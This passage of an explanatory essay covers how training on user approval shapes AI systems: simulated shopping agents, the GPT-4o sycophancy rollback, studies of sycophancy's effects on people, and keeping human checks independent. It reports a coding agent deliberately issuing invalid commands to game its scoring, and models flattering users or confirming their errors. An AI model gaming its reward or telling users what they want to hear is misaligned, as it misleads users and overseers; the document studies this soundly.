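The table shows the share of exam tasks that the agents completed on the first and last days. They never practised the telecom tasks.

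| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, strict reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, strict reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

Learning from failures that the user had thanked it for had the clearest effect on the larger model, which lost nearly all its airline skill. The smaller model may have avoided this because it learned from only about two conversations a day. The losses in telecom skill need another explanation, because they also happened when every lesson was correct. About three quarters of those correct lessons came from airline tasks, so training may have narrowed the models' skills. Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as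 noise, and the study had no runs without training for comparison.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) had analysed a similar problem in theory. When people rate an AI system but see only part of what it does, training can reward the system for making its results look better than they are. Kongsilp's results can be explained more simply, by the agent repeating conversations that had ended in thanks.

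### Errors in feedback and errors at the task

The models' errors probably became less like a human shopper's. After collapsing, the models bought something on only 4% of exam tasks, less often than before any training. A person sent to buy loafers may choose the wrong size or overspend, but will rarely browse until time runs out. Kongsilp didn't have people attempt the same tasks, so we can't calculate error consistency.

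The human error in these runs was in the feedback, in reactions that gave a wrong impression of how good the model's answers were. In the emotion-judgement experiment, people's own answers were the training data, so the network learned the errors they made at the task itself. A user's thanks contain no answer to copy. They only help select which of its own attempts the model will repeat, so the model can't learn from them a mistake that it never makes itself.

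However, training a model on its users' thanks can teach it to keep the mistakes they don't notice. Suppose an agent fails on 40 of 100 requests, and customers notice half of those failures. They complain about those 20 conversations and thank the agent for the other 80, including the 20 failures they missed. If training removes only the failures that customers complain about, the next version will be more accurate, failing on 20 requests instead of 40, but customers won't notice any of the remaining failures.

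This would be a kind of convergence between the agent's errors and its users' blind spots, but Kongsilp's results can't show whether it happened. The larger agent lost so much ability that it probably failed in obvious ways too.

The experiments also use simulated users who never learn, so the results can only show how feedback changes the model, not how the model changes users' judgement. A real shopper who got nothing for a week might stop being polite, switch to another tool or come to expect less.

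The models were tiny by current standards. A larger model might judge its own work better, and if it failed less often, fewer of the attempts users thanked it for would be failures. The shopping model also learned mostly one habit, completing a purchase, and a subtler skill might take longer to learn and to lose.

### Thanks from real users

Kongsilp designed the shopper to be polite, but real customers also hide dissatisfaction. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, describes a customer of a fundraising platform who wrote civilly about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent, and then rated the conversation 1 out of 5. Potteiger had GPT-5.4 estimate customers' satisfaction from the text of 70,450 support conversations. Where customers had left a rating, the estimates correlated with it at 0.47. The model identified only 31% of the conversations rated 3 or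 lower.

A system that relied on the text would therefore have missed about two thirds of the unhappy customers. Only 5.55% of the conversations were rated, though, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. Potteiger also works for the company whose platform did the analysis. A rating measures the customer's satisfaction, which doesn't always match whether the agent solved the problem.

Researchers often count thanks as a sign of success anyway. The labelling guide in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which studies programmers' messages to an AI assistant, lists "thanks!" as evidence of satisfaction. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes thanking ChatGPT as a social gesture that often closes a successful exchange. Thanks may indicate success in most cases, but the airline and retail results show that it isn't sufficient evidence when the assistant fails often or the user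 can't check the outcome.

Sincere, well-informed praise can also be a bad training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real conversations. Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with requests that it should have refused. Such users can see the outcome but want something the developers don't.

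Simulated users may make learning from feedback look easier than it is. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether feedback was relevant, pointed to a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, but real users did so on only 50.4%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of task.

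### Learning from more than approval

Several recent methods try to learn from users while relying less on whether the users sound pleased. They would handle the customer whose flights were never cancelled in different ways.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both approval and corrections. A judge model reads the user's next message and votes several times on whether the last response was good, bad or neither. The majority vote becomes the reward. If the message contains a correction, such as a complaint that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge also turns it into a hint. The agent then trains towards what it would have written with that hint. The paper treats a short "thanks, looks good" as strong evidence of a response's quality, so the system would probably reward the agent for the uncancelled flights.

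The method in Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues' *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does without a separate judge. The model calculates how likely each word of its answer was, first as it originally wrote it and then with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for each word is:

signal = ln(probability with the user's message / probability without it)

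Suppose a user asks for only YES or NO, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 20% to 5%, the signal for that word is ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five main tests. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. Messages unrelated to the answer produced almost no training signal, but positive reactions reinforced the answer that came before them. A user who sincerely thanks the model without noticing that its answer failed could therefore teach it to repeat the failure. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless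 feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

Li and colleagues instead sort feedback before the model learns from it. They split each message into parts and compare each part with the original request. If every correct answer would need to meet the user's point, as with a factual correction, the model learns it as default behaviour. If the point is an optional refinement, such as a request for a cooking analogy, a separate component learns when to apply it. The model learns nothing from other feedback. A bare "thank you" doesn't specify any property the answer should have, so under these rules the model should learn nothing from the loafers or the flights.

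This method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 with simulated feedback, but real feedback improved a 14-billion-parameter model's score on new requests from real users by only about one point. Li and colleagues tested two successive rounds of updates, and performance improved in both. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would last, since Kongsilp's strict reader also seemed to work well at first and declined only after two weeks of nightly training.

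*UPSHIFT* (2026) combines many of one user's reactions into a single adjustment that steers the model's internal activity towards what that user seems to prefer, without changing the model's weights. Combining reactions should average out the occasional misleading one, but not one that the user gives every time, such as thanking the agent at the end of every conversation.

Another option is to learn from what users do, since a shopper may reply politely and still give up without buying anything. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe such a system at Cursor, which makes coding tools. Cursor trains its coding agent on signals such as whether users keep the agent's edits, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

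The agent also learned to exploit the scoring. The developers had been discarding examples in which it issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also avoided risky edits by asking questions, since it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues changed the scoring to stop both behaviors. These errors came from the developers' rules, not from users. Users' actions can also mislead in the same way as their thanks, because a programmer may keep faulty code without noticing the fault.

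Feedback can come from the environment itself, which politeness doesn't affect. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models on simple text games in which each move produced a description of its result, such as hitting a wall or falling into a hole. The models improved over successive rounds. A customer-service agent could get similar feedback if it could check the database after trying to cancel a flight.

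Corrections sometimes contain information that the model couldn't have found alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to improve flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the user's criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. Another language model was used to judge whether the problem was fixed, and its judgments on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. The criticism also helped in a test with planted errors, where the agreement was much better.

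Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at cases in which only the answer written with criticism had fixed the problem. When a strong model compared the two answers from real conversations, it preferred the fixed one only 34% to 54% of the time. A developer who relied on such a model to choose training examples could discard the most instructive corrections.

But users' corrections can be wrong. One user in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* argued that ChatGPT must be wrong because a friend had scored 84 out of 100. If a mistaken correction gets through the filter, the model learns the user's wrong answer. A system that ignores thanks and learns from corrections is therefore less likely to repeat hidden failures, but more likely to pick up people's own mistakes. The benchmark gains reported for these methods don't show how often models learn such mistakes.

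## Chatbots updated on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become too agreeable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, whereas Kongsilp's nightly fine-tuning involved simulated customers and very small models.

### The GPT-4o update

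The model behind ChatGPT at the time was GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers first train such a model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

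The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the cost of accuracy.

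Changing the weight given to users' ratings can reverse which answer a model learns to prefer. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total score, 0.74 to 0.66, if ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering answer leads 0.72 to 0.68 if they make up 40%.

An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new thumbs ratings, so it's unclear how much they contributed. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can also worsen sycophancy in some cases.

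Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update.

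The A/B test was a weak check on this problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. If users favour agreeable answers, a model that has learned to be agreeable will score well in both training and the test. Similarly, the firm in the knapsack theory checked its models against decisions that earlier models had influenced.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

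Within a week, OpenAI announced changes to its release checks. It would test for sycophancy, and problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Hands-on testing would count for more, and volunteers would try some updates first. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help with flattery that people soon tire of, but people could stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that had made them surer of a mistake.

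### Errors that follow each user

A sycophantic model's mistakes depend on what the user believes. If one user believes a medicine is safe to take with alcohol and another believes it isn't, a model that agrees with both gives one of them a wrong answer.

Suppose a user would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a model would answer 90 correctly, with independent errors. The user states an opinion on every question, and the model switches to the user's answer on half of the questions where they disagree.

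| | Model keeps its own answer | Model gives in half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| User's errors that the model corrects | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Errors that both make | 2 | 11 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.55 |

The model's accuracy falls by only five points, but it corrects half as many of the user's mistakes. It would still score 90% on a test that asked the same questions without stating an opinion. This may partly explain why OpenAI's tests missed the problem, although the company says only that the tests weren't broad or deep enough.

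Collecting ratings from many people doesn't average these errors out, because a sycophantic model learns to agree with whoever is using it. It can repeat any mistake its current user makes, even a rare one. The network in the emotion-judgement experiment, by contrast, learned a single bias that its trainers had on average.

Chatbots often agree with users' mistakes in tests. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which users simply stated a wrong belief. Models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed.

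Rates also vary between models and subjects. *Intersectional Sycophancy* (2026), as summarised in CHATS-Lab's research index *Human–AI Coevolution*, tested models in 768 conversations with 128 user personas. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano averaged a sycophancy score of 2.96, compared with 1.74 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores were 41% higher in philosophy than in mathematics, perhaps because wrong answers are easier to recognise in mathematics. Both models are small, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models in use at the end of 2026.

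### What agreement does to people

Models can also side with users without endorsing any factual claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model replies that they did what was right for them, the model contradicts the user's words but still approves of what they did.

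Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 11,587 queries and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The queries included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. Choosing only these posts fixed the human rate at zero, but the result held when Cheng and colleagues used other people's judgements as the baseline. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

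Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effect of such answers. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the difference, on scales from 1 to 7, between people who received agreeable replies and those who received disapproving ones.

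| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after agreeable ones. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the difference.

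People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described the agreeable models as objective, fair or honest.

Unlike in the emotion-judgement experiment, labelling a reply as AI did not significantly change how much it influenced people's judgement of the dispute, even though they trusted the supposed AI less. Friendlier wording did not significantly change that judgement either.

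Cheng and colleagues compared agreeable replies only with disapproving ones, so some of the gap may have arisen because disapproval made people doubt themselves, rather than because agreement made them surer. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took these as approval. In the third experiment, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some of the people who felt more in the right may well have been right.

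### Growing surer without getting closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths used a task with a known answer, a variant of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked what rule it followed. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers rising by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

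| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess while fitting the rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit both the guess and the rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. The random group also lost a lot of confidence, which was reasonable because most of them still hadn't found the rule. Nearly everyone who used the ordinary chatbot was wrong, yet that group's confidence rose.

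In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Praise apparently did no extra harm, and the harm seems to come mainly from how the chatbot selected evidence.

Batista and Griffiths explain this using Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a belief after seeing new evidence:

new belief in a rule = (old belief × probability of the evidence under that rule) / (the same product, summed over all the rules considered)

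Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6, everyone thinks there is an 80% chance that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and a 20% chance that it is "any even numbers". In line with these chances, 80% of people tell the chatbot the first rule and 20% tell it the second. The chatbot then invents an example that fits whichever rule it was told.

People who stated the first rule see a sequence like 8-10-12, which rises by two, as all sequences under that rule do. Suppose only a tenth of sequences under the second rule rise by two. Belief in the first rule then increases from 80% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%. Most people who stated the second rule see a sequence like 2-8-14, which rules out the first rule, but the other tenth see one that rises by two.

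Now 82% of people are about 98% sure of the wrong rule, and 18% know that it's wrong. Average belief in the wrong rule is still 80%. Batista and Griffiths proved that this average stays the same whenever users choose which rule to state in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If the chatbot had drawn examples from the true rule, 90% of people would have seen one that ruled out the wrong rule.

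Everyone in this scenario updates their beliefs correctly given their assumptions. Their one mistake is to treat the examples as evidence about the world, when the chatbot generated them to fit the guess. Someone who realised this would stay at 80%. Checking the chatbot's statements for accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them needs to be false.

The experiment was short, with a median of 5.4 minutes, and participants had no personal stake in the puzzle. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. Even if everyone who dropped out had failed, roughly a quarter of the random group would have found the rule.

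Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on users' approval may have made GPT-5.1 choose confirming examples, but the results don't show that it did. The model may instead have treated each guess as a request for verification, or continued the conversation in the way most consistent with what the user had said.

### The parts of the loop

Together, these findings suggest a loop in which users' approval makes a model more agreeable and its agreement makes users more confident. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

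| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users reward agreement | Higher quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and approval in OpenAI's A/B test | Observed |
| Training on approval makes a model more agreeable | The GPT-4o update, which changed several things at once | Change observed, cause partly inferred |
| Agreement makes users surer | The dispute and rule-discovery experiments | Observed within single sessions |
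| Surer users reward agreement even more | None | Inferred |

Sycophancy could increase even if the last step never happens. As long as users like agreement as much as they do now, every round of training on their ratings pushes the model further toward agreement until another reward signal stops it. The last step would speed up the process. To test whether that step happens, researchers could give one group an agreeable chatbot and another a franker one for several weeks, then have both groups rate the same answers.

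Users' reactions can also work against sycophancy. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the update. The few people in the A/B test had liked the new version, but the problem was obvious within days of the full release. A milder increase in agreement might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

If the loop runs as described, the model and its user come to share more errors mostly because the model moves towards the user's beliefs. In the emotion-judgement experiment, people took on a stronger bias from the network, whereas here they would mainly become more confident in mistakes they already had, making those mistakes harder for anyone else to correct.

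### A faster loop within one conversation

People and chatbots may also reinforce each other's mistakes without retraining, because a chatbot's answers depend on what the user has already said. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this bidirectional belief amplification. A worried user describes a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which influences the next answer. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, this could continue for weeks.

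Dohnány and colleagues focus mainly on paranoia and delusions, and two of them report similar patterns in their own patients. To test the idea, they simulated 300 conversations that began with a user wondering why coworkers hadn't invited them to lunch. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user, another played the chatbot, and a third rated each message for paranoia. More paranoid messages from the user predicted more paranoid replies from the chatbot (coefficient 0.45), and more paranoid replies also predicted more paranoid messages from the user (0.37).

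This is weak evidence about people, since a language model played the user. The researchers also told it how paranoid to be and gave the chatbot one of six personalities, some of which reinforced paranoia. They describe much of their account as speculative and don't know how common such spirals are.

Combining separate results gives better evidence. *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) found that models became steadily more sycophantic as users expressed more certainty. Batista and Griffiths found that confirming answers made people more certain. If users expressed that added certainty in their next message, the model would agree with them even more, completing a feedback loop within minutes. No experiment has yet tested both steps in the same conversation.

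*Ask Don't Tell* also found a fairly simple way to weaken the loop. Rephrasing the user's statement as a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

The effects of long-term use are still uncertain. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, discuss a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but loneliness may have led people to use it more. Hopkins and colleagues also discuss reports of suicides that followed long chatbot use, but say no one has established a direct causal link.

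### Products that learn from their users

Coding assistants have the fastest update cycles among the products whose developers have described how they learn from users, because programmers accept or reject suggestions all day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

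In a simplified version of their scoring rule, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected score is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. After this training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Most of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

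Like training on customers' thanks, this rule can reward mistakes that users don't notice. A faulty suggestion that 60% of users accept scores 0.35 on average, while a correct but unfamiliar one that 20% accept scores −0.05. Training on these scores would favour the faulty one.

Jackson and colleagues can update their coding agent at Cursor every five hours. They run each version through automated tests before releasing it, a check that doesn't depend on users' approval. They are also exploring versions for particular organisations. These would learn from fewer people, so a mistake common in one company would be less likely to average out.

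Data from users also goes into larger, less frequent releases. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together. The training data included trillions of tokens (fragments of text) from Cursor, covering many kinds of interaction between programmers and their tools. In December, Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that Cursor had a new name and a rebuilt agent system. It's unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues under the new name.

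OpenAI's accounts describe a much slower cycle for ChatGPT, with five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. These accounts date from spring 2025, so they don't establish how the company uses ratings in its current models.

GitHub began training its models on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, on 24 April 2026. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains that the change covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opt out, and excludes business customers. The data includes suggestions that users accepted or modified, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub doesn't say how often it retrains its models. It reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several languages, but higher acceptance doesn't show that the suggestions had fewer faults.

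## Keeping human checks independent while the system learns

A model and the doctor who checks it can both become more accurate while the doctor catches fewer of the model's mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier kappa example, that each misjudges 20 of the same 100 cases and that they share 12 of those errors. A doctor working without the model's output could catch the model's other 8 mistakes. After several updates, each misjudges only 15 cases, but they share 13 of those errors, so the doctor could catch only 2. These numbers are hypothetical.

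| | Before the updates | After the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each | 80% | 85% |
| Shared errors | 12 | 13 |
| Model errors the doctor would catch | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Cases on which they disagree | 16 | 4 |
| Kappa | 0.5 | 0.84 |

After the updates, even someone who always knew whether to believe the doctor or the model would be right on 87 cases instead of 88. A hospital that tracked only accuracy and disagreement would miss this decline and think the updates had gone well. The catch rate in the table is also a best case, because a doctor who sees the model's answer first may accept some errors they would have caught alone.

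### Fresh labels from people who haven't seen the output

Developers can limit the buildup of a model's errors in its own training data by continuing to add independent human labels. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how much this helps. In each round of their process, people label *m* new items, the current model labels another *k*, and the developers train the next model on everything collected so far. Bias here means a measurable skew in the model's labels, such as in the share of people in cooking photographs that it labels as female.

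Suppose a newly trained model leans at most δ further than its training data. After many rounds, people have supplied a share *m* / (*m* + *k*) of that data, which contains no extra bias. The rest has the extra bias of the models that labelled it, which we can call *B*. The next model reproduces the average of the two and adds at most δ of its own. In the worst case, the bias stops growing when

*B* = (*k* / (*m* + *k*)) × *B* + δ

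which gives *B* = ((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × δ.

Taori and Hashimoto proved that the extra bias stays within this limit no matter how many rounds there are, as long as δ doesn't rise as the data grow. If people supply half of the new labels, the limit is 2δ. If they supply a fifth, it is 5δ, and if they supply none, there is no limit.

One experiment used a large set of small images, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it supplied 50%, the share rose by 0.3 points and its accuracy by 2.4.

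Fresh labels helped much less in a second experiment, on photographs of activities that more often showed women. The original labels were 70% female, but the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this share had reached 97% when people supplied a fifth of the new labels, and 95% when they supplied half. The theoretical limit was at least 40 points because δ was about 20 points, but the share could rise only 30 points above the original 70%. For activities that more often showed men, the model's predictions became more male.

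The size of δ depends partly on how a model turns uncertainty into an answer. A model that always gives the more likely answer can amplify a bias, as happened in the emotion-judgement experiment. Answering at random in the same proportions as the labels avoids this but reduces accuracy. Suppose people have labelled two thirds of a set of healthcare workers as nurses and the rest as doctors, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes them. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time will preserve that proportion but match only 56% of the labels, while a model that always answers "nurse" will match 67%.

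Taori and Hashimoto found a similar difference when the language model GPT-2 completed sentences and supplied 80% of its new training text. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive writing. The average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per text when the model searched for the likeliest continuation, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it chose words with some randomness. The larger rise exceeded their calculated limit because the search method doesn't meet the conditions of their proof. Deliberately overtraining the model limited the search method's final average to 0.8, but the model then wrote less coherently and memorised more of its training text.

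The limit also depends on human labels staying the same over time. If half of the new labels nominally come from people, but those people accept the model's answer on half of their items, only a quarter of the labels are independent, and the limit doubles from 2δ to 4δ. Because the calculation measures extra bias relative to human labels, it doesn't cover errors that people make on their own.

Human labellers need to work without seeing the model's output. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. Identifying delirium is partly a matter of judgement, so the team hid the model's predictions from its assessors. The team also had to consider whether different assessors would agree and whether the same assessor would give the same answer twice.

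Careful labelling of this kind takes a lot of expert time, and hospitals often collect new cases slowly. Feng and colleagues point out that simple updates can work well when data are scarce. The simplest is recalibration, which adjusts the risk scores without retraining the whole model. For example, if 30% of patients with a score of 20% deteriorate, recalibration can raise that score to 30%. This usually doesn't change how patients rank by risk, so it neither adds nor corrects mistakes about who is sicker.

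Months of using the tool may also shift assessors' unaided judgement, as people's judgement shifted in the emotion-judgement experiment, and hiding the output doesn't undo that. At least some labels should therefore come from people who don't use the tool, although experts who have never worked with it may become hard to find once it is widely used.

### Testing people as well as the model

Independent labels protect the training data, but a hospital also needs to know whether its doctors can still catch the model's mistakes. It could keep some cases with known outcomes out of the training data and give them to both the model and the doctors, who would answer without seeing the model's output. The hospital could then calculate the accuracy of each, their error consistency, and how often the doctors are right when the model is wrong.

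The outcomes must come from something other than the assisted diagnosis, such as a biopsy or later follow-up. Hospital records alone aren't enough, because accepted false alarms and successful treatment can both distort them. Follow-up takes time, so Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking an earlier outcome. A hospital using a model that predicts 30-day survival could check how well the model predicts five-day survival, and investigate if those predictions get worse. This gives earlier warning but can't replace checking the final outcome.

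Feng and colleagues consider a random hold-out set of patients, whose doctors get no alerts, the statistically best way to measure a model's performance in current use. However, they note that hospitals' quality-improvement work normally allows only minor departures from standard care. Testing doctors on past cases avoids this problem because no current patient goes without an alert. But doctors may concentrate harder in a test than on a busy ward, so their scores may overstate how much they catch in practice.

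A hundred test cases would be too few. If the doctor catches 8 of 20 model errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 22% to 61%, and if they catch 2 of 15, it could be from 4% to 38%. The drop in the opening example could therefore be due to chance. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, the ranges would be about 33% to 47% and 9% to 20%. Testing with a more accurate model takes even more cases, because a model that is 99% accurate makes only ten errors in 1,000 ordinary cases. Testers can save time by selecting cases they know the model gets wrong and mixing them with others.

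Doctors should take the test before they start using the tool and then at regular intervals, with new cases of similar difficulty each time and ideally alongside a group that doesn't use the tool. No published study seems to have evaluated such testing in a system that keeps learning. The case for it comes from the colonoscopy study and the tissue-sample experiment, in which people's performance without AI was worse after they had worked with it.

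The results could go on a control chart, a graph with limits that mark normal variation. Feng and colleagues simulated one for a system that warns of low blood pressure. When they changed the relationship between the patients' measurements and their later blood pressure, the chart raised an alarm after five more patients. A real change may be smaller and take longer to detect. In the opening example, a chart set to detect only falling accuracy would never raise an alarm, but a chart of the catch rate could.

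A company that sells a model can compare results from many hospitals, but it has a financial interest in favorable results. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that an independent body monitor the model, even if the company helps design the monitoring.

### Recording which labels the model influenced

Developers can't give independent labels extra weight, or leave out influenced ones, unless they know which are which. The tagging scheme described at the start can't distinguish clinicians who agreed with a suggestion from those who deferred to it. Asking clinicians to record an answer before they see the suggestion would solve this, but it would add time to every case.

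Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's suggestion gives developers a label that the suggestion couldn't have affected, even if it hardly protects the final decision, as in the mammogram study. Developers could train on the first reading and use the final one for patient care, though the training data would then miss any real corrections that the suggestion prompted.

A model may encounter the same observation in several written forms. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to a fault, and a source that is right 80% of the time reports that fault. Its estimate should rise to 80%. If two people repeat the report and the model counts all three versions as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 98.5%, although nobody has checked anything new.

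In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues trained two small language models to avoid this mistake. Each report came with a record of the earlier reports it was derived from. The training penalised a model for changing its answer after a mere repetition and for failing to respond correctly to a new observation.

With ordinary training on the task, eight repetitions shifted one model's estimates by about as much as a move from 80% to 92%, compared with 80% to 81% with the new method. The models' responses to new evidence also became more accurate, so the smaller shift didn't come from ignoring all reports. In a simulated feedback loop, where a more confident model prompted more repetitions, the new method reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure.

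Huang and colleagues used synthetic evidence and gave the models correct records. In ordinary use, someone would have to work out that a colleague's statement came from a chatbot. Watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in generated text) may help identify copied passages, but they can't show that a doctor chose a diagnosis because of a model's suggestion.

### Training a model to be right where people err

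Developers can also try to make a model's errors differ from people's. In the opening example, an 80% accurate model that shared 4 errors with the doctor would leave fewer mistakes uncaught than an 85% accurate one that shared 13. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) introduced general methods for training a model this way. Developers had usually trained the most accurate model they could and then decided which cases to send to a person. Wilder and colleagues trained the model jointly with the rule for when to consult a person.

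For each case, the value of the team's decision was roughly:

team value = *q* × (value of the person's answer − *c*) + (1 − *q*) × value of the model's answer

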